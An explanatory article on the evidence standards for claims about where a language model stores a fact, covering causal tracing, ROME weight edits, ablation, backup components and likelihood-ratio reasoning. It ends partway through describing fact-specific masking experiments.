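# Evidence standards for establishing where a language model stores a fact

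## What a claim about where a fact is stored says

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. In the process, it learns facts. A competent model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although nobody entered that fact in a database. The information must be somewhere in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and researchers often attribute it to a particular layer, neuron, or weight matrix. The location matters to anyone who wants to correct an outdated fact in a model, delete a private or dangerous one, or audit what the model has learned.

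Researchers disagree about how good the evidence is. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), a paper on building fact-storing networks by construction, cites "strong empirical evidence" that the model's MLP layers (explained below) are a locus of factual storage. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, call the view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading". In experiments on both sides, researchers change something inside a model and observe how its answers change. Much of the dispute is about what these experiments can establish.

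### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and an MLP layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the result as a residual stream: a running vector at each token position, equal to the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. If $h_l$ is the stream at one position after block $l$, then

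$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

where $a_l$ is the output of the attention layer and $m_l$ that of the MLP layer. The stream does no computing of its own. It carries what the layers write, and what one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it.

Attention layers move information between positions by reading from the stream at one token and writing to it at another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. It multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a non-linear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each entry of the vector between the two matrices is a neuron.

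In the example, the model has to produce "Paris" at the position of "is", one token after the country's name. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) reports that earlier layers enrich the stream at the subject's position with the subject's attributes, and attention then extracts the attribute that answers the question. Replacing the subject's stream with an earlier, less enriched version cut the rate of successful extraction by up to 50 per cent. Several components therefore take part in recalling one fact, and disturbing any of them may change the answer.

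### A weight matrix as a memory

A matrix can hold facts by a method that goes back to work by Kohonen and by Anderson in 1972. Choose an input direction $k$, the key, and an output direction $v$, the value. The product $vk^T$ is a matrix, and if $k$ has length one, multiplying that matrix by $k$ gives back $v$. To hold several pairs, add their matrices together:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T, \qquad W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

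When the keys are orthogonal, every dot product in the last sum is zero and $W$ returns exactly the right value.

Take two facts. Let the key for France be (1, 0) and the key for Italy (0, 1). Let the value (0, 1) stand for Paris and (1, 0) for Rome. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

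Multiplying $W$ by the France key gives (0, 1), Paris, and by the Italy key (1, 0), Rome.

Now let the keys overlap, as they plausibly would for two European countries. Give Italy the key (0.6, 0.8), which still has length one but has a dot product of 0.6 with the France key. The matrix becomes

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and France now returns (0.6, 1): Paris, with 0.6 of Rome mixed in. A model that picks the strongest candidate still answers correctly. But add a third pair, for the Colosseum, with key (0.6, −0.8) and the value for Rome, and France returns (1.2, 1). The answer flips to Rome, although nobody touched the France pair. This is a small warning for everything that follows, because it means that an experimenter can change the answer about France by changing weights that hold a different fact.

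Keys in real models overlap somewhat, because $d$ dimensions have room for only $d$ orthogonal keys. But as *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) points out, random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, which is often good enough. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that with random keys a $d \times d$ matrix can hold close to $d^2$ associations, up to logarithmic factors, as long as each key has its own answer and the right answer only needs to score highest. At that density, the facts share the same matrix entries.

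Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, applied this picture to individual neurons in trained MLP layers. A neuron's input weights are its key and its output weights are its value. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, found the training passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, such as text ending in a time range or text about television shows. In the upper layers, the token that a neuron's value scored highest matched the next word in the neuron's top passage up to 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.0004 per cent for a random guess.

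That supports the key–value form. It gives much weaker support to the idea that a single neuron holds (France, capital, Paris), because most of the patterns were broader than one fact and a typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, a layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the whole second matrix of the MLP layer as the memory. The key is the full pattern of neuron activity and the value is what the layer adds to the stream, so a single key–value pair may involve thousands of neurons.

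### What a full claim specifies

To claim that a model stores a fact at some site is to claim both that the weights there hold the information linking the fact's subject and relation to its object, and that the model normally gets the information from there. In a well-known general version of this claim, Meng and colleagues propose that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts while processing the last token of the subject's name. To test such a claim about one fact, a researcher has to specify more than the site's location.

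A claim about where a fact is stored needs to specify which questions test the fact, because a model that completes "The capital of France is" may fail on "Paris is the capital of". It also needs to specify the type of unit that stores the fact (layer, neuron, matrix, or rank-one piece of a matrix) and its size. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, the residual stream has 1,024 dimensions and each MLP layer has 4,096 neurons. An MLP layer there has about 8.4 million weights, while a neuron has 2,048 and a rank-one piece of one matrix can be described with 5,120 numbers. Placing a fact somewhere in 8.4 million weights is a fairly weak claim. Placing it in the whole model is true of every fact the model can recall, so it doesn't help locate any of them.

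The claim also needs control sites, meaning places of the same kind and size that get the same treatment, and a measurement with a threshold. An invented claim that is complete and can be refuted might read: "A rank-one piece of the second MLP matrix in layer 5 stores (France, capital, Paris). Across forty phrasings, removing it cuts accuracy from 95 to below 10 per cent and doesn't change answers about other capitals. Removing any of a hundred equally large pieces elsewhere leaves accuracy above 90 per cent."

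Few papers are this explicit about their assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers that make causal claims about the insides of models and found that none had a section on the assumptions needed to justify those claims. They object that researchers report a good score on a validation measure as though it established which causal account is true.

### Readable, causally active, editable

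People often mistake three properties of a site for storage. Information is *readable* at a site if a simple classifier can recover it from the activity there. A site is *causally active* if intervening on it changes the model's answer. It is *editable* if changing only its weights changes the answer in the intended way.

Readability is the easiest kind of evidence to obtain. Information that layer 5 writes into the residual stream is likely to be readable at layer 20 too, where it is only passing through, and it may play no part in the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that decodability is an association, and that researchers sometimes use it to support claims about the effects of interventions.

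Showing that a component is causally active is better evidence, but a component can be causally active without storing the fact. For example, scrambling the embedding of the word "France" will also make the model lose the capital. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond to one particular person or thing. Multiplying such a neuron's activity by a negative number made the model much worse at retrieving facts about that entity, while control entities stayed near their baseline. Switching on one such neuron was often enough to make the model produce facts consistent with the entity. The paper calls these neurons "access points", which seems appropriately cautious, because a neuron that identifies the entity so that later layers can look up its attributes would produce the same results.

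Editability seems to be the most direct evidence of where a fact is stored because it concerns weights rather than activity, but it may not identify the original location. Meng and colleagues themselves conjecture that any one of the middle MLP layers could equally well store a given fact. If they are right, a rank-one edit that writes a new fact into layer 17 shows that layer 17 can store it, but not where the old fact was stored.

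Having all three properties doesn't show that a component stores the fact, because a component that only selects or passes on the information could have them too. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) likewise holds that an attention head needs matched interventional tests before anyone assigns it a role, even if it matters to behaviour, carries decodable information and has an effect that comes and goes with ablation (removing its contribution).

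### Rival explanations

Suppose, then, that an experiment at some site has come out positive. At least four explanations compete with storage.

**The site routes or transforms information held elsewhere.** In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations each. When training could adjust the embeddings, the facts were stored in the embeddings. Each subject's vector was a blend of all its answers, and the MLP layer picked out the answer for the queried relation. The researchers then froze the MLP, drew new random facts and computed new subject embeddings to encode them. With the same MLP, the model answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly, so the MLP cannot have been holding the old facts, even though removing it would wreck every answer.

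In the control, where the embeddings were frozen at random values, the same kind of model could also learn the facts perfectly, given enough dimensions, but the facts had to be stored in the other weights. Nichani and colleagues prove that in a one-layer transformer either the attention weights or the MLP weights can store the facts, if there are enough of those weights. We therefore can't tell from correct answers alone which weights store the facts. For pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. However, *Darkness Visible* (2026) argues from a test on 160 factual prompts that a late MLP layer in one language model mostly amplifies or corrects a prediction already under way, and does not retrieve facts.

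**An intervention can override the model's normal answer.** A strong enough push towards "Rome" at almost any late point in the model will make it answer "Rome", whatever it would otherwise have answered. This reveals little about where the usual answer comes from, because the experimenter supplied the new one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of one way of finding interpretable features, therefore argues that a claim about mechanism must concern the computation that the unmodified model uses. The negative multiplication in the entity-neuron experiment may have the same problem, since it adds a reversed signal as well as removing the original.

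**The site is one copy among several.** Hochman and colleagues found a second sufficient set of layers for about 80 per cent of the facts they tested in two 8-billion-parameter models, but they could not tell whether the models use it in ordinary runs. That makes this rival hard to classify. If the model uses both copies, a claim about one of them is true but incomplete, whereas a spare copy that the model does not normally use fails the second half of the definition.

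**The site may matter for only one form of question.** Word order alone may change where the model extracts the answer. Hochman and colleagues note earlier findings that when the relation comes after the subject, as in "France's capital is", the model can also extract the answer at later positions, with help from deeper layers. A site found with one template may therefore be where the model handles that template.

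### How much a result counts for

The weight of a piece of evidence depends on how well it separates storage from these rivals. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the site stores the fact divided by the probability of the same result if it does not:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{stored at the site})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{not stored at the site})}$$

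The odds one should give the claim after seeing the result are the odds one gave it before, multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is one, even a striking result is not evidence for or against the claim.

Suppose, for illustration, that one of a model's 32 layers stores a fact and each layer is equally likely to be the one. Any given layer then has a 3.1 per cent chance of being the right one. If an edit succeeds 95 per cent of the time at the right layer and 80 per cent of the time at a wrong one, success is only about 1.2 times as likely at the right layer, and it raises the tested layer's probability to just 3.7 per cent. Suppose a second test succeeds 60 per cent of the time at the right layer and 3 per cent of the time at a wrong one. Success is then 20 times as likely at the right layer, and it raises the probability from 3.1 to 39 per cent. The second test is much better evidence,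 even though the right layer fails it 40 per cent of the time.

The bottom of the fraction is an average over all the rivals, weighted by how likely each of them is. Suppose routing accounts for half of the probability that the site does not store the fact, and suppose a routing site would pass the test every time. Then the denominator is at least one half and the ratio can never exceed two. Running five more tests that a routing site would also pass does not help, because the ceiling applies to the whole set of results together. What helps is a test that the surviving rival would probably fail, and the available kinds of evidence differ in which rivals they put at risk:

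- A successful weight edit puts few of the rivals at risk, though checking it on paraphrases bears on whether the site serves only one form of question.
- Removing and restoring the model's own activity tests for override, and can reveal extra copies when the answer survives the removal.
- Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, bear on routing, since a general-purpose router can be in place before the model learns a particular fact and a store has to change when it does.
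- Training-data attribution bears on routing as well, if one can show that the documents which taught the fact left their mark at the site.
- Parameter decomposition splits the weights into simple parts as training left them, which guards against override and can expose a router as a part that serves many unrelated facts.
- Causal-abstraction tests put both routing and override at risk, by checking whether swapping what the site carries has the effect that a specific causal model predicts.
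- Questions that chain several facts together test whether the site serves only one form of question.
- Models whose storage site is known in advance bear on all four rivals, because there an experimenter can count how often each test picks the wrong place and so put real numbers into the ratio.

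## What a successful weight edit shows

The use of weight edits to support storage claims comes largely from Meng and colleagues. They searched GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) for the internal activity that mattered most to its factual answers, then changed the weights of one MLP layer in that region so that the model gave a different answer. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), worked well, and they took this as confirmation that the MLP layers they had found store facts. Many later methods use the same approach, called locate-then-edit. But a successful edit supports the claimed location only if a similar edit elsewhere would have worked less well.

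### Causal tracing

The locating step, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the experimenter records the model's internal activations as it processes the prompt. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. This obscures which building the prompt is about, so the model usually names the wrong city. The third run repeats the corrupted one, but the experimenter restores one activation from the clean run, at one layer and one token. The effect of that activation is the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle".

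Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 per cent. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points of the loss. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. When Meng and colleagues also froze the MLP layers at their corrupted values, restoring the stream at the lowest layers no longer raised the probability. Freezing the attention layers did not have a comparable effect.

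Causal tracing is decent evidence that MLP layers in the middle of the model take part in recalling facts, but weaker evidence about where the facts are stored. The MLP result comes from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer had a negligible effect, as Meng and colleagues report in an appendix. The averages also obscure exceptions. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not the last one. Tracing also measures activity, so a layer that only routes information would score well too. Much of the argument therefore had to rest on the edit, which changes weights.

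### The update works on an empty matrix

ROME changes $W$, the second matrix of one MLP layer. For the key $k_*$, it takes the layer's neuron activity at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over several texts that end with that name. To find the value $v_*$, the method runs a gradient search for a vector that makes the model predict the new object when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages vectors that change what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be. All this happens before any weight changes. The search has already found an output that produces the new answer, and what remains is to make the matrix emit it:

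$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Here $C$ records which directions the layer's keys usually take, estimated from 100,000 samples of its activity on Wikipedia text. It steers the change away from directions that other inputs use. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ makes the denominator cancel:

$$W' k_* = W k_* + (v_* - W k_*) = v_*$$

The old matrix has dropped out. The edited matrix returns $v_*$ whatever $W$ contained, even if it contained nothing.

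The small matrix from the previous section shows this in numbers. The key for France was (1, 0), the key for Italy (0.6, 0.8), the value for Paris (0, 1) and the value for Rome (1, 0). With those two keys,

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

where $k_*$ is the France key. Now edit France's capital to Rome twice, once in the matrix that holds both facts and once in a matrix of zeros:

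$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\1&0\end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0&0.75\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Both edited matrices return exactly (1, 0), Rome, for France. Both also leave Italy alone: the first returned (1, 0.6) for Italy before the edit and still does, and the second returned (0, 0) and still does. So the edit changes its target and spares the neighbour in a matrix that never held a fact about either country. (A real layer has far more keys than dimensions, so there the sparing is only approximate.)

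An edit can still fail because the search finds no $v_*$ that works, or because a new phrasing produces a key too far from $k_*$. Both depend on the rest of the model. An edit in the last layer, for example, should fail for most prompts, because no later attention layer can carry a vector from the subject's position to the position where the answer appears. A successful edit shows that the key reaches the site reliably and that later layers respond to what the site writes, but it doesn't show what the site held before the edit.

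### Edits succeed in most layers

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements, such as one that places the Eiffel Tower outside Paris. Across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one 100 per cent of the time on the edited prompt and 96.4 per cent of the time on paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects such as the Louvre, the true answer was more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100 per cent on the edited prompt, but the true answer was more probable for neighbouring subjects in only 40.4 per cent of cases.

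*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) tested ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits generalised best at the last token of the subject and around layer 18, close to the peak of the tracing results. This is the paper's best evidence that tracing and editing identify the same location. However, it compares averages over many facts, and the best layer depends on the editing method. In the same model, ordinary fine-tuning did best at layer 1, and fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight could move did best at layer 0. If the best layer to edit were the one that stores the fact, it shouldn't change with the editing method. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) also cites recent work in which edits to deeper MLP and attention layers did better than edits to early MLP layers.

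Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer, restoring five layers at a time, and then edited the fact separately at nine layers. Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

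ROME's rewrite score averaged 99 per cent at layer 6, its default for this model, and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing, but the edits still worked. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite score. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total to 94.8 per cent.

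The 94.7 per cent figure needs care because average scores were above 96 per cent at every layer but the last. Most of the variance must therefore come from the contrast between that layer and the others, and such high scores leave little variation for tracing to predict. Paraphrase scores are a useful check because the layer explains much less of their variance, 27.9 per cent for ROME, and tracing still added only 2.4 points. The overall pattern also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

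Writing in a false answer may be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks. Tracing Reversal makes the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy. Fact Erasure lowers the probability of the true answer, and Fact Amplification raises it. Fact Forcing makes the model give the true answer even though the subject is noisy, which closely matches the set-up of causal tracing. The table gives the percentage of variance in rewrite score that the regressions explained for two of the four editing methods the researchers tried.

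| Editing task | ROME: layer only | ROME: layer and tracing | Fine-tuning five layers: layer only | Fine-tuning five layers: layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer (original task) | 94.7 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Tracing Reversal | 29.4 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Fact Erasure | 85.7 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| Fact Amplification | 88.0 | 88.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Fact Forcing | 42.2 | 42.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

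Fact Forcing is a partial exception. With fine-tuning, tracing added about 3 points, a statistically clear but small effect. Some agreement is expected, since Fact Forcing uses the same noisy input and target answer as tracing. The erasure result counts more heavily against the storage interpretation, because a fact's location should matter most when the aim is to erase it.

These results show that tracing scores and edit success can't both be good measures of where a fact is stored. They don't show which is the poor measure, and both could be. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates over five or ten other layers.

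More recent models behave similarly. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, searched for the best layer for each individual edit in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. In most cases, using one fixed layer per model worked almost as well. On CounterFact, GPT-2 XL scored 98.7 per cent with its fixed layer and 100 per cent with the best layer for each fact. The good layers differed between models but not much between datasets. These results could arise because some layers are easy to edit, which is a simpler explanation than each model keeping most of its facts in one layer.

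Datta and colleagues also edited layers chosen at random, averaging over three per model, on a set of question-answering facts. Edits at random layers reached 82 to 96 per cent accuracy on the edited question, compared with 95 to 99 per cent at layers chosen by their gradient-based method. The gap was larger on paraphrases. In GPT-2 XL, accuracy was 59 per cent at random layers and 82 per cent at the chosen one. They report that causal tracing also picks better layers than chance does, so it has some practical value on average for choosing where to edit, even though it fails to predict the results for individual facts.

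### When the control gets a worse edit

Comparing a site with random sites can mislead if the edit favours the chosen site. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a clear case in Alpaca-7B, whose attention layers contain 1,024 heads, parallel units that move information between tokens. Following an earlier method, they trained a simple classifier on each head's activity to tell true answers from false ones. The answers came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They kept the 16 heads where the classifier was most accurate.

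Their first edit pushed the output of those heads in the direction that separated true from false answers. The model's answers became more truthful while remaining informative, and editing the selected heads worked far better than editing any of 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). This would usually count as a good result, but the selection and the edit both relied on the same activity statistics. Where those statistics were noisy, the edit was bound to be poor, even if a better edit to the same head would have worked.

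So they replaced the fixed push with an optimised edit, a rank-one weight change trained on pairs of true and false answers and restricted to act through the chosen heads. This worked about as well at the selected heads as training the attention output weights throughout the model, and it often worked just as well at the random heads. They then tried 24 randomly sampled single heads. Five matched the full training, and none of those five had high classifier accuracy. The selected heads, however, kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities of fixed answers rather than on what the model writes.

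This experiment tested truthfulness and attention heads rather than one fact in MLP weights, so the rate of 5 in 24 is weak evidence of how many sites could control one fact. Truthfulness is a broad tendency that edits could plausibly shift from many places, and the optimised edits were trained on 6,560 pairs. An edit that changes only the capital of France needs a site where the activity for France differs enough from the activity for Italy, and a random attention head may not be such a site. But the same caution about method applies to single facts, because a chosen site can beat random sites merely because the edit suits it better. For MLP layers, the closest parallel is ROME's score of over 96 per cent at nearly every layer of GPT-J.

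### The old answer often survives

If an edit replaced the stored fact, the old answer should be hard to recover, but in recent experiments it usually wasn't. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, edited facts with ROME and with MEMIT, a related method for making many edits at once. They used one set of edits to train a single mask that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero, then applied the mask to other edits. Across three models and both methods, the masked model preferred the original answer in 68 to 82 per cent of the unseen edits. The mask removed 4.5 to 15.3 per cent of the layer's weights.

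A mask can't contain the answers to facts it wasn't trained on, so the information must have survived the edit. Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits suppress the old fact by making later attention layers attend too strongly to the new signal. But the mask removes edited weights, so it may partly undo the edit, in which case the old answer could still be coming from the edited matrix.

In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a sequence of 16 artificial input vectors and placed it before each question, leaving the edited weights unchanged. Across three models and five editing methods, this prefix restored the model's original top answer for about 80 per cent of edited facts not used in training, compared with 49 per cent for a prefix of ordinary text. Because the weights stayed the same, the prefix did not simply reverse the edit. It could still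 alter the key, so that the same matrix responds with its old contents instead of the edit. Either way, the new answer had not replaced the old one, and we still don't know where the old one was stored.

The edited models' high confidence is a further sign of override. In Holmov and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 XL assigned the original answers an average probability of 4.5 per cent before editing, and assigned the false answers 87 per cent after ROME. Swapping one stored object for another should not by itself raise the probability so much. Makelov and colleagues have linked rank-one edits to a similar problem, in which an intervention works through a normally dormant pathway.

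### What edits do establish, and the controls they need

A successful edit still shows that the weights at a site can control the answer. That may be enough for someone correcting an outdated fact, although edits often fail to update facts that follow from the new one. ROME's high scores on paraphrases also show that the last token of the subject is a good place to attach a new attribute. Hase and colleagues accept this finding and credit causal tracing with helping to reveal it.

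A failed edit can be more informative than a successful one. If a site stores a fact and the model normally reads it from there, a well-optimised edit to that site should nearly always change the answer, so a failure casts serious doubt on the claim that the fact is stored and read there.

A successful edit is evidence of storage only if the experimenter runs the same test at control sites, using the best edit available for each one, with settings tuned for that site. Wang and Veitch used a learning rate for single heads that was 20 times the one they used for all heads together, so a control edited with settings tuned for another site might fail for that reason alone. The edits should also have the same number of adjustable weights, the same rank, the same search effort, and a similar limit on the size of the change. To limit override, it would be sensible to stop each edit when the new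 answer is about as probable as the old one was.

Paraphrases are necessary because success on the edited prompt barely separates good sites from bad ones. The test also needs facts that the edit should leave alone, including close neighbours. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 XL's accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated questions only from 24.2 to 23.2 per cent, but its score on CounterFact's neighbouring subjects fell from 78.1 to 40.4. General text is also worth checking, because Holmov and colleagues found that ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5 on average.

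The results on fixed best layers suggest editing other facts at the same site as a further control. If layer 6 is the best place to edit almost any fact, then successfully editing the capital of France there reflects a general property of the layer. To show that layer 6 stores this fact in particular, its advantage over other layers has to be larger for this fact than for others.

### How much an edit is worth

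If exactly one of GPT-J's 28 layers stores the fact, and there is no reason to favour any of them, each layer has a 3.6 per cent probability of being the one. Without controls, the only evidence is that an edit worked. If we treat the rewrite scores as success rates, and generously assign the 99 per cent to the storing layer and 96 per cent to the others, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.96, or 1.03, so a successful edit raises the edited layer's probability to 3.7 per cent. A failed edit would be four times as likely at a layer that does not store the fact, so it would lower the probability to about 0.9 per cent.

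Matched edits at all 28 layers show which layer does best. Suppose the storing layer does best half the time, and the other 27 are equally likely to do best the rest of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 27, and the probability that the best-performing layer stores the fact rises from 3.6 to 50 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show how much controls can strengthen the evidence.

If some layers are easier to edit than others, a layer's coming first in an editing comparison may be little evidence that it stores the fact. If the winning layer would come first for 90 per cent of the facts it stores and 80 per cent of the facts it doesn't, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.1 and the probability that it stores the fact drops to 4.0 per cent. Comparing edits to the same layer across different facts guards against this error.

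Routing is harder to deal with because a store and a router can both control the answer. If half of the other layers are routers that respond to edits as well as the store does, the ratio again can't exceed 2, so even perfectly controlled edits can't raise the probability that a layer is the store above 6.9 per cent.

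## Removing and restoring components

A weight edit gives the model a new answer, so its success depends partly on what the experimenter wrote into the weights. Ablation and activation patching use only what the model already has. A component is necessary if ablating it makes the answer disappear. Patching copies a component's activity from a normal run into a run that lacks the subject, and the component is sufficient if this restores the answer. If neither intervention changes the model's answers about other facts, the component is also specific to the fact.

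Causal tracing is this kind of patching, so the same objection applies. A component that only relays the answer can pass a sufficiency test, because the copied activity may already contain "Paris".

One difficulty with ablation is choosing what to replace the component's output with. Zeros are the simplest choice, but later layers may rarely receive such an input in normal use. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer, so removing one large contribution can amplify everything that remains. Experimenters often use the component's output from an unrelated prompt instead. A single substitute gives a noisy result, so they average over several.

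### How backups hide a site

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablation can badly understate what a component does. They prompted a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family with facts from CounterFact and measured both how much each layer's output added directly to the score of the model's top answer and how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer's output also changes the input to later layers.

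Later layers compensated for the loss. In one example, when McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before, and some late MLP layers that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the compensation.

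These measurements come from the last token of the prompt, where the model extracts the answer, so they show backups for extraction but not necessarily for storage. Backups are a problem for any ablation test, though, and Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Co-Ablation* how severe it can be. They studied a known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads help write the name. Removing all three changed the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the three together with the eight did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

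Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component to any test that examines components one at a time in the intact model. Their remedy is to measure a component $u$ twice, with a set of components $S$ in place and with $S$ removed:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without } S \; - \; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with } S$$

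A hypothetical model correctly answers 95 per cent of questions about France's capital. Removing site A lowers this to 93 per cent, removing site B changes nothing, and removing both lowers it to 10 per cent. Removing B therefore lowers accuracy by 83 percentage points once A is gone, compared with 0 when A is intact. An irrelevant site would have no effect whether or not A was present.

On the name-copying circuit, this score ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. The result depended on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth, damage to the answer and overall effect on the output, the score's success rate fell to 40 per cent. The circuit copies a name from the prompt and doesn't recall a fact, so we can't infer from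 these numbers how common dormant backups are in factual recall.

If a model still gives the same answer after a site is ablated, this is weaker evidence against the site storing the fact than it appears, because a backup elsewhere may supply the answer. Suppose the answer survives 40 per cent of the time when the ablated site stores the fact and 95 per cent of the time when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for a surviving answer is then 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, which lowers the probability that the site stores the fact from 50 per cent to 30 per cent. If the answer survived only 5 per cent of the time when the site stores the fact, the probability would fall to 5 per cent.

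### Masks for one fact in one format

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) used necessity, sufficiency and specificity as criteria when searching for the components a model uses for a fact. They tested whether the model uses the same components however someone asks about the fact. The formats included open questions, filling in a blank, multiple choice, picking the incorrect option from two, and judging a statement true or false.

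For each combination of fact and format, they trained a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which MLP neurons and attention heads belong to the site. The training minimised a sum of four penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}$$

- The necessity term is the squared gap between the right answer's probability after the selected components are set to zero and the level expected by chance. For open questions that level is 0, for four-way multiple choice 0.25, and for true-or-false statements 0.5. In the choice formats, a further term rewards the mask for making the model pick a wrong option, so that the mask doesn't simply break the model's ability to answer such questions.
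- For sufficiency, the experimenters replace the subject with placeholder letters, so that "France" becomes something like "xx". They then copy in the selected components' activity from the normal prompt. The penalty is the squared gap between the resulting probability of the right answer and its normal probability.
- The specificity term penalises any change to other facts in the same format or to the same fact in other formats, under both the removal and the copying.
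- The sparsity term penalises each component selected, which keeps the site small.

Elhelo and colleagues trained each mask on five phrasings and tested it on two others. They trained the masks for the same fact one at a time, excluding components already used in earlier masks, so the sites could not overlap.

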